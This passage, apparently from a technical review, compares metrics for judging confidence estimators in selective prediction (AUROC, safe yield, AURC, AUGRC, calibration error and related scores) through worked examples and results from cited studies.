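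**The share of correct answers accepted when few wrong answers are accepted** is one point on the ROC curve. For example, an estimator might accept 50% of the correct answers at a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Like the AUROC, these two shares do not depend on how many answers are correct, so they do not give the error rate that users will see. In this example, 2.4% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the model were right 80% of the time, and 13% if it were right 40% of the time.

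**Partial AUROC** averages over a range of operating points. Dividing the area by the width of the range puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For the invented estimators A and B from the previous section, the relevant range at a 20% tolerance ends at v = 0.25. The partial AUROC up to that point is 0.48 for A and 0.31 for B. This ranking is correct because only A has a yield above zero.

Two estimators can have the same partial AUROC over a well-chosen range and still differ in yield. At a 30% tolerance, the limit on v rises to 0.43, and both estimators have a partial AUROC of 0.53 up to that limit, but B's yield is almost twice A's. This happens because partial AUROC weights all points in the range equally, while yield depends on the furthest point that meets the tolerance.

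**The share of errors above 0.8** measures how often wrong answers get high confidence. In the study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, P(True) scored 41% to 45% of wrong answers above 0.8 across the three medical datasets, compared with 1% to 4% for BICR. This matters if the threshold is already fixed at 0.8 or if clinicians read the scores as probabilities.

The share of errors scored above 0.8 is a poor guide when the threshold can be set from data. Halving every score would bring this share to zero but leave the ranking unchanged. An estimator can also achieve a low share by giving few high scores to right and wrong answers alike. On PATH-VQA, a set of pathology questions, BICR had far fewer errors above 0.8 than P(True), but 47% of the tenth of answers it scored highest were wrong, compared with 34% for P(True).

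### Ties and the number of distinct scores

A score with V distinct values allows at most V operating points, not counting the one that accepts no answers. Luo and colleagues assume no ties when they define their metrics, so coverage can change by one answer at a time. That assumption is reasonable for a probe with a continuous output, but not for a model that gives nearly every answer a confidence of 0.9 or 1.

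A score with only two values shows how far yield and AUROC can differ. If the higher value goes to a share u of the correct answers and a share v of the wrong ones, the AUROC is (1 + u − v)/2, because ties count as one half. If u is 0.9, v is 0.3 and half of all answers are correct, the AUROC is 0.80, but 25% of the answers with the higher value are wrong. The yield is therefore zero at every tolerance below 25% and rises to 60% at 25%.

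Seifi and colleagues tested a score of this kind, in which the model may reply "UNKNOWN" instead of answering. They compared it with confidence stated as a number:

| Type of answer | AUROC, "UNKNOWN" | AUROC, stated number | Yield at 20%, "UNKNOWN" | Yield at 20%, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.61 | 0.58 | 22% | 33% |
| One sentence | 0.67 | 0.62 | 34% | 39% |
| Long | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0% | 14% |

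On short and one-sentence answers, the two-valued score had the higher AUROC but the lower yield. The stated numbers were very coarse: 81% of the readable ones were at the maximum. Repeated sampling was nearly as coarse on multiple-choice questions, where ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups of equivalent answers on average.

To study this problem, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked nine language models, seven of them commercial, yes-or-no questions from three English benchmarks. They excluded two combinations with unreadable outputs, which left 25 model-benchmark pairs. Across these pairs, a single stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of the test cases shared the most common level.

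They then built a finer score by asking each model ten sub-questions and combining the results with a regression trained on labelled examples. The median number of levels rose to 228, and the largest tie shrank to 3% of cases. But the finer score required ten times as many model calls and had a higher yield at a 5% tolerance in only 11 of the 25 pairs. It often ranked answers worse than the stated confidence did, especially when the model was accurate. More levels let an operator choose coverage more precisely but do not make the accepted answers more reliable.

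Simpler ways of creating distinct confidence levels did not help. When Sun and colleagues asked models to report confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six pairs they tested. Adding random noise to the scores left coverage unchanged in 17 of 18 pairs.

One apparent improvement in Sun and colleagues' results came from how they measured coverage. For GPT-4o-mini, token probabilities were so close to 1 that a fixed list of 200 evenly spaced thresholds could not separate them, and the yield at a 5% tolerance was between 0% and 5%. Spreading the scores out without changing their order raised the yield to between 63% and 75%. They note that a system using exact thresholds would have gained nothing from this. The calculation should therefore try every distinct score as a threshold, unless the deployed system is restricted to a fixed list.

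Some researchers split ties at random. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) defines acceptance this way, and *ShiftGuard* computes its risk-coverage curve using the expected error rate over random orders of the tied answers. Suppose 100 of 400 answers share the top score and 5 of them are wrong, while the next 100 share a lower score and 25 of them are wrong. At a 10% tolerance, keeping ties together gives a yield of 25%. Accepting a third of the second group at random raises the yield to about 33%, with an expected error rate just under 10%.

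Random splitting cannot help an estimator whose top group already has too many errors, because a random part of the group has the same expected error rate. Random splitting may also treat two cases with identical scores differently by chance, which a hospital or court might not accept. A reported yield should use the rule the deployed system will follow.

### Coverage from 5% to 30% tolerance

The results of Rodriguez and Rohrbach show what coarse scores do across a range of tolerances. These are some of the yields of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math-Digits, by training method and tolerance:

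| Training method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR: rewards correct answers only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLCR: also rewards confidence near 1 when right and 0 when wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 68.3 | 81.4 | 97.6 |
| CAR-MSCR: adds a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 69.5 | 80.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| RLSR: rewards a good ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 100 |
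| CARE: rewards varied scores on the correct side of a shared threshold | 34.5 | 58.4 | 74.2 | 85.0 | 94.8 | 100 |

RLSR here is adapted from Luo and colleagues' method, and CARE is Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own method. The RLVR model used only four confidence values, and the possible thresholds gave error rates between 33.8% and 35.7%. Its yield was therefore zero at every tolerance in the table. The yield of the other baselines stayed near zero until the tolerance was loose enough to admit one large group of answers, and then jumped.

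Variety in the scores accounted for part of CARE's advantage. Its average yield at a 5% tolerance over three mathematics tests was 42.4%. This fell to 30.2% without the reward for using distinct values, to 20.1% without the reward for spreading scores across the scale, and to 16.3% with both of those rewards but without the one based on the threshold. Like the noise experiment of Sun and colleagues, the last result suggests that extra values help only if they carry information about which answers are right.

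### The objection that one tolerance is arbitrary

A yield reported at a single tolerance may not match any user's situation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their tolerances of 10% and 20% first approximations, because the right value depends on the institution and on the harm an error would do. A small change in tolerance can also change the yield greatly. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used RLCR to train Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model, on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model's yield was zero at a 5% tolerance and 92.3% at 10%.

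The choice of tolerance can also decide which method wins. On Big-Math-Digits, CAR-MSCR had a yield of 69.5% at a 15% tolerance and RLSR had none, but at 20% RLSR was ahead by three percentage points. A researcher who saw these results first could choose a tolerance that favored either method.

The remedy is to report safe yield as a curve over a range of tolerances fixed before anyone sees the results. The curve never falls as the tolerance loosens, since any threshold that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. Plotting the curve requires no new labels and almost no extra computation. Users with different tolerances can each read off their own yield, and if one estimator's curve is higher throughout the range, they can all choose that estimator without agreeing on a tolerance.

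The model and the test set limit the useful range of tolerances. Once the tolerance reaches the model's overall error rate, every estimator has a yield of 100%, because the system can accept every answer. At low tolerances, the limit comes from the size of the test set. A threshold that accepts n answers can only have an error rate of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, so a 1% tolerance allows no errors until the system accepts at least 100 answers. On a small test set, the yield at that tolerance therefore depends on little more than where the first mistake falls in the confidence ranking.

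A curve also shows how much a difference in AUROC matters in practice. On HotpotQA, the Qwen models trained with RLCR and CARE had AUROCs of 0.788 and 0.807. Their yields were 34.7% and 74.7% at a 5% tolerance, 87.5% and 93.5% at 10%, and 100% for both at 15%. The choice between them matters a lot at a 5% tolerance but not at 15%.

Curves should be separate for each dataset, because an average can hide the jumps. RLVR had an average yield of 33.3% over the three mathematics tests at every tolerance from 10% to 30%, even though it had zero yield on Big-Math-Digits. Accepting every answer on one test and none on the other two would give the same average.

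When a contract or regulator sets a single tolerance for a user, the yield at that tolerance is the right headline figure. The curve around it is still useful because it shows whether a slightly stricter limit would reduce coverage by a few percentage points or eliminate nearly all of it.

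## Areas under the risk-coverage curve and which errors they weight

Researchers often want a single number for comparing confidence estimators, even when nobody has chosen an error tolerance or a coverage. Many average the selective risk over all coverages, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where smaller is better. Unlike the AUROC, the AURC gives much more weight to errors near the top of the confidence ranking, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

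### Definitions

Sort the N answers from the highest score to the lowest, and let R_k be the error rate among the first k. Then:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

Herzog and colleagues average over the possible orders of examples with tied scores, as *ShiftGuard* does, so the AURC can include coverages that no threshold reaches.

A random order has a selective risk of about 1 − a at every coverage, where a is the accuracy, so its AURC is also 1 − a. A perfect order accepts no errors until the coverage c reaches a. After that its selective risk is 1 − a/c, and its AURC comes to (1 − a) + a ln a. Excess AURC, or E-AURC, subtracts this unavoidable part:

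E-AURC = AURC − (1 − a) − a ln a

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced E-AURC in 2018 to measure ranking quality separately from the model's accuracy. It subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking from the estimator's AURC, which does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. Random scores have an E-AURC of −a ln a, where a is the model's accuracy. This is 0.347 at 50% accuracy and 0.095 at 90%, so a useless estimator looks better on the more accurate model. Herzog and colleagues use E-AURC as their main measure of reliability in malware detection, so they read it alongside the classifier's performance on all the apps. When several estimators score the same answers from the same model, AURC and E-AURC always rank them in the same order.

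Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area, the AUGRC. It uses the generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all answers, including those the system defers. If a system accepts 40 of 100 answers and 4 of them are wrong, the selective risk is 10% and the generalised risk is 4%. With E_k as the number of errors among the first k answers:

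AUGRC = (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_N) / N²

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) puts an area on a scale where a random order gets 0 and a perfect order gets 1:

PRR = (area for a random order − area for the estimator) / (area for a random order − area for a perfect order)

The areas in this formula can be computed from either generalised or selective risk. With generalised risk over all coverages, the PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it contains no information that the AUROC lacks. With selective risk, the PRR is a rescaled AURC.

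### The areas for estimators A and B

The hypothetical estimators A and B from the AUROC discussion show how far these metrics can differ. Both score the same 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. A ranks 40 correct answers at the top, B ranks 60 wrong answers at the bottom, and both mix the rest.

For A, the first 20% of coverage contains no errors. Five in eight of the remaining answers are wrong, so the selective risk at coverage c is 0.625(c − 0.2)/c. For B, the selective risk is 2/7 up to 70% coverage and 1 − 0.5/c after that. Integrating over coverage gives:

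AURC of A = 0.625 × (0.8 − 0.2 ln 5) = 0.299

AURC of B = 0.7 × 2/7 + 0.3 + 0.5 ln 0.7 = 0.322

The generalised risk is the selective risk multiplied by c. For A it is 0.625(c − 0.2) after the first 20%. For B it is 2c/7 up to 70% coverage and c − 0.5 after that. The corresponding areas are:

AUGRC of A = 0.625 × 0.8² / 2 = 0.200

AUGRC of B = 0.070 + 0.105 = 0.175

| | A | B | Perfect order | Random order |
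|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.299 | 0.322 | 0.153 | 0.500 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.168 | 0 | 0.347 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| PRR from selective risk (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| PRR from generalised risk (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

A is better on AURC, E-AURC and the first version of the PRR, and B is better on the other metrics. Two papers using different versions of the PRR could therefore reach opposite conclusions about these estimators while both reporting a "PRR".

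AURC ranks A above B, which is correct for a user with a 20% tolerance, because A has the higher yield there. But a user with a 30% tolerance would get almost twice the yield from B, so no single area can rank the two correctly for both users.

### How much each error counts

An error in position k of the ranking is among the accepted answers at every coverage from k answers upwards. It makes up 1/k of the first k answers, 1/(k + 1) of the first k + 1, and so on down to 1/N of all the answers. Its total contribution to the AURC is therefore:

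(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)

For a large test set, the sum in brackets is close to −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with the same score or a lower one. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that the AURC is exactly the average error with these weights. The weights average 1 over all answers, so the AURC is the ordinary error rate with some errors counted as more than one error and others as less than one.

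For the AUGRC, the weight of an error is simply G, because the error counts equally at every coverage that includes it.

| Position of the error | G | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way down the ranking | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts about 44 times as much as one near the bottom in the AURC, and about 10 times as much in the AUGRC. The two metrics differ most at the very top. If one of ten answers is wrong, moving the wrong answer from second place to first raises the AURC by 0.100, about as much as moving it from last place to fourth. Each step up the ranking raises the AUGRC by 0.01.

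These weights depend only on an error's rank, not on the harm it does. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that the AURC can favour the worse of two systems when some errors do more harm than others.

The AUGRC has another interpretation that explains its link to the AUROC. Because an error's weight is the share of answers ranked below it, the AUGRC is the probability that, if someone draws two answers at random, the first is wrong and has the higher score. The second answer is either correct or also wrong. The first case has probability a(1 − a) × (1 − AUROC). In the second case, each of the two wrong answers is equally likely to have the higher score, which gives (1 − a)²/2. Therefore:

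AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For B, this is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.175, as before. If two estimators score the same answers, a is the same for both, so the AUGRC ranks them in the same order as the AUROC. Once a team has chosen its model, the AUGRC therefore adds nothing to the AUROC about which estimator is better.

The AUGRC is more useful when the estimators come with different models. Some methods change how a network is trained, which changes its answers as well as its confidence scores. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80, and another has an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.75. The second model has the lower AUROC but the better AUGRC (0.043 against 0.052, where lower is better), because it makes fewer errors. The AUGRC also works with graded errors, such as the share of a tumour's outline that a program gets wrong, while the AUROC requires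 every answer to be either right or wrong.

### The case against weighting confident errors heavily

At any single coverage, selective risk and generalised risk favour the same estimator, because generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. The choice between them matters only when averaging over coverages.

Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as a measure for a system with a fixed threshold. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know the chance that the answer is wrong. But Traub and colleagues argue that a general benchmark should measure the chance that any case entering the system ends as an undetected error, including cases that some thresholds would defer. They think averaging selective risk gives too much influence to a few confident errors.

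They also require a good metric to improve whenever either the accuracy or the ranking improves and the other stays the same. The AURC fails this test because B has a worse AURC than A, despite having the same accuracy and a higher AUROC. However, the test defines a better ranking as one with a higher AUROC. Someone who needs a strict tolerance would say that A has the better ranking and that the AURC correctly reflects this.

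Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence estimators for image classifiers on six datasets. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed which estimators were in the top three on five of the six. Both rankings were stable when they resampled each test set 500 times, so the differences came from the metrics, not chance. This is good evidence that the choice of area affects published rankings, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

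Their comparison of two methods on CIFAR-10 gives a stronger reason for caution. One method trains the network with an option to abstain, and the other measures the entropy of predictions averaged over several runs with random units switched off. The first had higher accuracy and AUROC, but the second had the better AURC. Four of the first method's 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 27%. The images it misclassified most confidently were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

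The AURC can penalise an estimator for labelling mistakes in the test set. Safe yield has the same problem at strict tolerances. Checking the labels of the few most confident errors is quick, and should be done before using either metric to choose an estimator.

The earlier example of moving one of A's wrong answers to the top of its ranking also shows how far one error can move the AURC when the test set is small. If the error that moved was the least confident one, A's AURC would rise by about 0.024, enough to put it behind B. Its AUGRC would rise by only 0.0025. The effect on users would depend on their tolerance:

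| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| AURC of A | 0.299 | 0.323 |
| AUGRC of A | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| Yield of A at a 20% tolerance | 29.4% | about 29% |
| Yield of A at a 2% tolerance | 20% | 0% |

The change in AURC wrongly suggests a problem for a user who tolerates 20% errors, who can still accept almost as many answers as before with A and still none with B. But if the user tolerates only 2%, the same error makes A unusable, and the change in AUGRC is far too small to show this.

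### The case for weighting them heavily

Herzog and colleagues considered the AUGRC but chose E-AURC because they wanted a metric that emphasises low coverages, where the AUGRC gives less weight to the selective risk. They reason that a confident error stays accepted even as the system rejects more of the uncertain cases. In malware detection, this means that a harmful app passes without an analyst seeing it.

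This argument fits a system that accepts only its most confident answers, but it fits the paper's own simulated deployment less well. The target there is to refer about 400 apps a month to analysts, on average 11.7% of incoming apps, so the system accepts about 88%. At that coverage, an error in the top 1% of the ranking and an error 80% of the way down are both accepted and do equal damage, but the AURC gives the first about 20 times the weight of the second.

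Two of the study's other measures suit this deployment better. The first is the share of each month's errors that fall among the 400 most uncertain apps, which an analyst with that budget would review. The second is the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of malware found, computed on the apps the system accepts. The two measures ranked the methods quite differently, with a rank correlation below 0.4 in absolute value, partly because the first counts missed malware and false alarms equally.

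The choice between E-AURC and AUGRC made little difference in this study because the two gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.91. They should disagree most when the estimators have similar overall quality but make their errors at different ends of the ranking, as A and B do.

### Leaving out the most confident answers

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, went further than Traub and colleagues by leaving out the high-confidence part of the curve. Their metric, E-AUoptRC, measures the excess area only from the coverage that equals the model's accuracy up to 100%. For a model that is right 84% of the time, that range is 84% to 100%. At 84% coverage, a perfect ranking would have deferred every error and nothing else.

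The two main reasons Ao and colleagues give are that answers before that point should already be trustworthy and that few real applications would discard more than half of the data. On ImageNet, the networks ViT and ConvNext had similar accuracies (83.3% and 83.5%) and almost the same E-AUoptRCs (0.0065 and 0.0064), but their E-AURCs were far apart (0.025 and 0.042). ViT's advantage in E-AURC came from very low coverages, which Ao and colleagues consider irrelevant to most applications.

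Their own results undermine the first reason. At a coverage equal to its accuracy, each of these networks still got 9.4% of the accepted answers wrong. A user with a 5% tolerance would have to accept fewer answers, which means using the part of the curve that the metric leaves out. That user may have good reason to prefer ViT. The second reason is sound for a system that must handle most cases by itself, but not for one that may start by accepting a small share of safe answers. The metric is 0.072 for A and 0.025 for B, which strongly favours B even though B has no yield at a 20% tolerance.

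Such a metric still counts confident errors. Any answer that the system accepts at 20% coverage, it also accepts at 90%, so an error there raises the curve at both points. If the area starts at coverage c₀, every error among the top c₀ of answers gets the same weight, −ln c₀, whether it is at the very top or just above the cut-off.

Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, use the same kind of limit to train networks to give better calibrated probabilities. They argue that the order of the most confident answers usually means little, so their training loss gives more weight to more confident answers up to a threshold and constant weight above it. This may be sensible for training, where the aim is to learn from uncertain examples, but the order could still matter to a user who will accept only the most confident answers.

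### Choosing the part of the curve

The relevant part of the curve depends on how much the system will defer. A system that accepts few answers needs its most confident answers to be right. One that rejects few needs its errors to be among the least confident answers. Dividing the coverage into ranges shows which estimator suits which system:

| Coverage | Average selective risk of A | Average selective risk of B | Perfect order |
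|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 30% | 3.9% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 30% to 70% | 36.0% | 28.6% | 7.9% |
| 70% to 100% | 47.6% | 40.6% | 40.6% |

B is better in the second and third ranges, but A's lead in the first is large enough to give it the better overall AURC. A hospital that plans to accept no more than 30% of answers should choose A, while a moderation team that can send at most 30% of posts to a person should choose B. In the moderation team's range, B does as well as a perfect ranking because all the answers it rejects are wrong.

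A PRR at a fixed rejection rate measures an estimator's performance on the least confident answers. If the system rejects 30% of the answers, the selective risk is 44.6% for A, 28.6% for B and for a perfect order, and 50% for a random order. The PRR is therefore 0.25 for A and 1 for B. Computing it from the area under the curve up to 30% rejection gives the same values here. The rejection rate has to accompany the PRR, because a PRR at 30% rejection and a PRR over the whole curve can favour different estimators.

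Most of the difference between AURC and AUGRC disappears when they are computed over a narrow range of coverages. Traub and colleagues themselves suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages are irrelevant. In each of the three ranges in the table, the partial AUGRC favours the same estimator as the partial AURC. The two metrics differ mainly because AURC gives 10% coverage as much weight as 90%, while AUGRC gives it a ninth as much. Their weightings differ little when all the coverages in the range are similar.

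Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, report areas of this kind. They divide the area by the width of the range, which turns it into an average selective risk:

partial AURC = (area under the curve from c₁ to c₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

The study tested seven vision-language models that decide whether content is safe on two benchmarks, for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Each model judged every item under 15 wordings of the prompt. The study compared three signals for deciding when to abstain: the entropy of the average score, the spread of the scores across prompts, and the margin of a single chosen prompt. The final prediction was the same whichever signal was used, so only the ranking differed. The table shows how many of the 14 combinations each signal won on error rate, with ties counted for both sides.

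| Measure | Entropy | Spread across prompts | Single-prompt margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial AURC, 50% to 100% coverage | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial AURC, 90% to 100% coverage | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Error at 90% coverage | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Error at 95% coverage | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Entropy won most often on every measure, but its lead over the spread shrank from nine combinations to two as the measure moved closer to particular operating points. A team that can defer only 5% or 10% of items would have overestimated entropy's advantage by looking only at the wider range. These win counts do not show how large the differences in error were.

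A partial area for the confident end should start at the coverage where about 30 answers are accepted, rather than at zero. As with safe yield, this minimum keeps a few chance results from having too much influence.

### When an area and a fixed point disagree

Even a suitable area can favour an estimator that is worse at the coverage a system will use. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give an example from screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They trained a network on photographs of the retina and tested ten rules for deciding which of 7,948 test images to pass to a person. They defined risk as the share of accepted patients needing treatment whom the network classified as safe, rather than as the overall error rate.

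One rule defers images when the network's highest class probability is low. Another defers the images on which repeated runs of the network disagree most about the two classes that need treatment.

| Rule | Area over all coverages | Missed patients at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Low highest probability | 0.639 ± 0.022 | 43.9% ± 1.7 |
| Disagreement about the classes needing treatment | 0.650 ± 0.013 | 40.9% ± 1.6 |

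The area slightly favours the first rule, but at 80% coverage the second misses fewer of the patients who need treatment. The difference in area is well within the reported uncertainty, which suggests that the rules are equivalent by area and differ modestly at 80% coverage. Neither rule would be the best choice, since the study's own method had an area of 0.285 and missed 30.2% of these patients at 80% coverage.

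Toure and Stephens explain that larger disagreements can arise when a rule does very well between 50% and 70% coverage, which can give it a good area, but is worse than another rule at 80%. A clinic that has decided to review one image in five should therefore compare the rules at 80% coverage, and use the area to check how the result would change if its review capacity changed.

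## Calibration errors and scores based on the cost of mistakes

AUROC, AURC and safe yield depend only on the order of the confidence scores. ECE and cost-based scores also depend on their numerical values. Cost-based scores measure what happens when someone uses those values to decide which answers to accept. Both ECE and cost-based scores are useful when decisions depend on the numerical values, but they can mislead a user who only wants the largest yield.

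### Calibration and yield

The constant confidence of 0.7 for a 70%-accurate model, described earlier, has an ECE of zero but also a safe yield of zero at any tolerance below 30%. A poorly calibrated estimator can still have a high yield. For example, an estimator that scores each of the same model's correct answers 0.55 and each wrong one 0.35 has an ECE of 0.42. But a threshold of 0.55 accepts all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so the yield is 70% at a tolerance of 10%.

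The usual remedy for poor calibration is to rescale the scores using labelled answers. For a single confidence score p, temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a fitted number T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. If the answers that scored 0.90 were right only 75% of the time, they are now perfectly calibrated. But the answers keep the same order, and a threshold of 0.91 accepts the same answers that a threshold of 0.99 accepted before. Any strictly increasing rescaling has this property, so it can change the ECE a great deal without changing the AUROC or the yield.

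Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, observed this in eight open-weight vision-language models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, answering questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, and the larger models were not consistently better calibrated. On open-ended questions, the stated confidence of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average ECE of 0.419. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the score, reduced it to 0.042. The AUROC did not change for any model; for Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0.710 before and after.

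To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues had to add new information. They sampled answers to the original image and to a slightly altered copy, and used the differences to estimate whether the model was relying on the image at all. Combining this signal with the stated confidence raised the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions to 0.771, but required 20 extra generations per question. On yes-or-no and other closed questions, the gains were inconsistent.

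Some common methods of recalibration do change the order of the answers:

- Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which can give the same value to answers that used to have different scores. Suppose the ten highest-scoring answers are all correct, the next ten include three errors and the ten after that include two. The method gives the second and third groups the same value, 0.75, because the lower-scoring group was the more accurate of the two. At a tolerance of 15%, the system could previously accept 20 answers with three errors. Now it must accept either 10 answers or 30, and 30 would include too many errors.
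- Temperature scaling of a classifier with three or more classes raises every class probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. An image with probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 starts out ahead of one with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. At a temperature of 0.5, their top probabilities become 0.69 and 0.75, so the second image is now ahead.
- Calibrating each task separately changes how answers to different tasks compare. In the earlier example of two tasks whose scores ran from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.4 to 0.5, separate calibration would give every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong one 0. A single threshold could then accept half of all answers without error instead of a quarter.

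A team that recalibrates in one of these ways should compute the yield again afterwards.

### What calibration makes possible

A threshold on calibrated confidence scores limits the error rate among accepted answers. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and higher scores are equally well calibrated, a system that accepts only answers scoring at least 0.9 will be wrong on at most 10% of them, apart from chance variation. A hospital could set this threshold before it had any labelled cases of its own, but it would be relying on calibration done by someone else on other patients to hold for its own patients.

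This threshold is safe but usually stricter than the tolerance requires. Suppose a calibrated score is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. A threshold of 0.9 accepts 17% of answers, with an average confidence of 0.95, so 5% of them are wrong. A threshold of 0.8 accepts 33% of answers, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an error rate of exactly 10%. The safe yield is therefore 33%, twice the coverage at 0.9. A user can find this lower threshold from the calibrated scores alone, by lowering the threshold until the average confidence of the accepted answers falls to 0.9.

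Calibration matters much less when a team has labeled cases from the place where the system will be used, because the team can count the errors each threshold lets through even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. Calibration still matters if clinicians read the scores as probabilities, or if the seriousness of an error varies from case to case, since each case then needs its own threshold.

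### Overconfidence that ECE overlooks

ECE weights each bin by the number of answers in it, so a serious problem in a small bin may barely change the total. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.98, but only ten of those 20 are right. The gap of 0.48 adds less than 0.01 to the ECE. If the rest of the scores are well calibrated, the estimator will still have a low ECE, even though half of the answers will be wrong for a user who accepts only those 20.

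The choice of bins also affects the measured error. After Platt scaling, the average error in the study by Byun and colleagues was 0.042 by ECE but 0.100 by a version whose bins all contain the same number of answers. They preferred the second version because most scores from overconfident models fall into a few ECE bins near 1, leaving too few answers in the others.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that the problem goes deeper than binning. ECE counts a gap of 0.05 equally at every level of confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, the gap means that 50% of answers are wrong instead of 45%. At 0.95, it means that 10% are wrong instead of 5%, twice as many as a reader of the score would expect. They propose measuring errors relative to the chance of error that the score implies. For N answers with confidence scores s, their calibrated size ratio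 is:

CSR = (1/N) × the sum of 1/(1 − s) over all wrong answers

A calibrated score has an expected CSR of 1, and values well above 1 are a sign of overconfidence. In a set of 1,000 answers, a single wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the CSR, because a calibrated estimator would make such an error only once in 10,000 answers at that confidence. The same error adds at most about 0.001 to the ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues proved that for any dataset with at least one wrong answer, the CSR can be made arbitrarily large while the ECE stays below 1/N.

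They also tested recalibration on 15 classification datasets, using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The CSR was more than one standard deviation too high on six datasets with the original scores, on 11 after isotonic regression and on three after Platt scaling. Chance alone would produce two or three such datasets. Isotonic regression did badly because it assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to its top step if all the calibration examples there happen to be correct. A confidence of 1 implies no chance of error, but later examples on that step can still be wrong.

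The CSR depends heavily on a few extreme scores. For one simulated set of perfectly calibrated scores close to 1, its standard deviation averaged more than 12, so a high CSR means little without its standard deviation. A constant score equal to the model's accuracy also has a CSR of exactly 1, so the metric can detect dangerous scores but can't identify useful ones.

### Target calibration error

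A user who sets a threshold to keep errors below 10% wants to know whether the error rate will really be about 10% on new answers. ECE does not measure this. Phillips and colleagues therefore used the target calibration error (TCE), which takes four steps:

1. Choose a range of target error rates α. They used 5% to 30%.
2. For each target, find the threshold that accepts the most answers on one labelled set while keeping the error rate there at or below α.
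3. Apply this threshold to a separate test set and record the error rate R(α) among the accepted answers.
4. Average the absolute gap |R(α) − α| over all the targets.

For example, if targets of 5%, 10% and 20% lead to error rates of 9%, 12% and 19%, the gaps are 4, 2 and 1 percentage points and the TCE is 0.023.

TCE measures whether an error rate observed on one sample carries over to another. Despite its name, it does not depend on whether the scores are calibrated as probabilities. The threshold comes from labelled answers, so a strictly increasing rescaling moves the threshold along with the scores and leaves the TCE unchanged. With small samples, much of the difference between the two error rates can be chance. The labelled set and the test set of Phillips and colleagues had about 150 questions each, and if a threshold accepts 30 of them, one more error raises the error rate by more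 than three percentage points.

TCE measures how close the error rates among accepted answers are to their targets, but not how many answers the system accepts. An estimator that accepts 2% of answers and one that accepts 60% have the same TCE if their error rates are equally close to the targets. Because TCE uses the absolute difference, it also penalizes error rates below the target. With a target of 5%, error rates of 3% and 7% count the same, although only 7% exceeds the promised limit.

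When a threshold accepts no answers, there is no error rate to measure, so Phillips and colleagues use the model's overall error rate instead. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, rejecting every answer at a 10% target counts as a 20-point gap, even though no errors reach the user. A report that includes TCE should therefore give the coverage at each target, the share of targets at which the system accepted nothing, and how often the error rate was above the target rather than below it.

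### Deciding by expected cost

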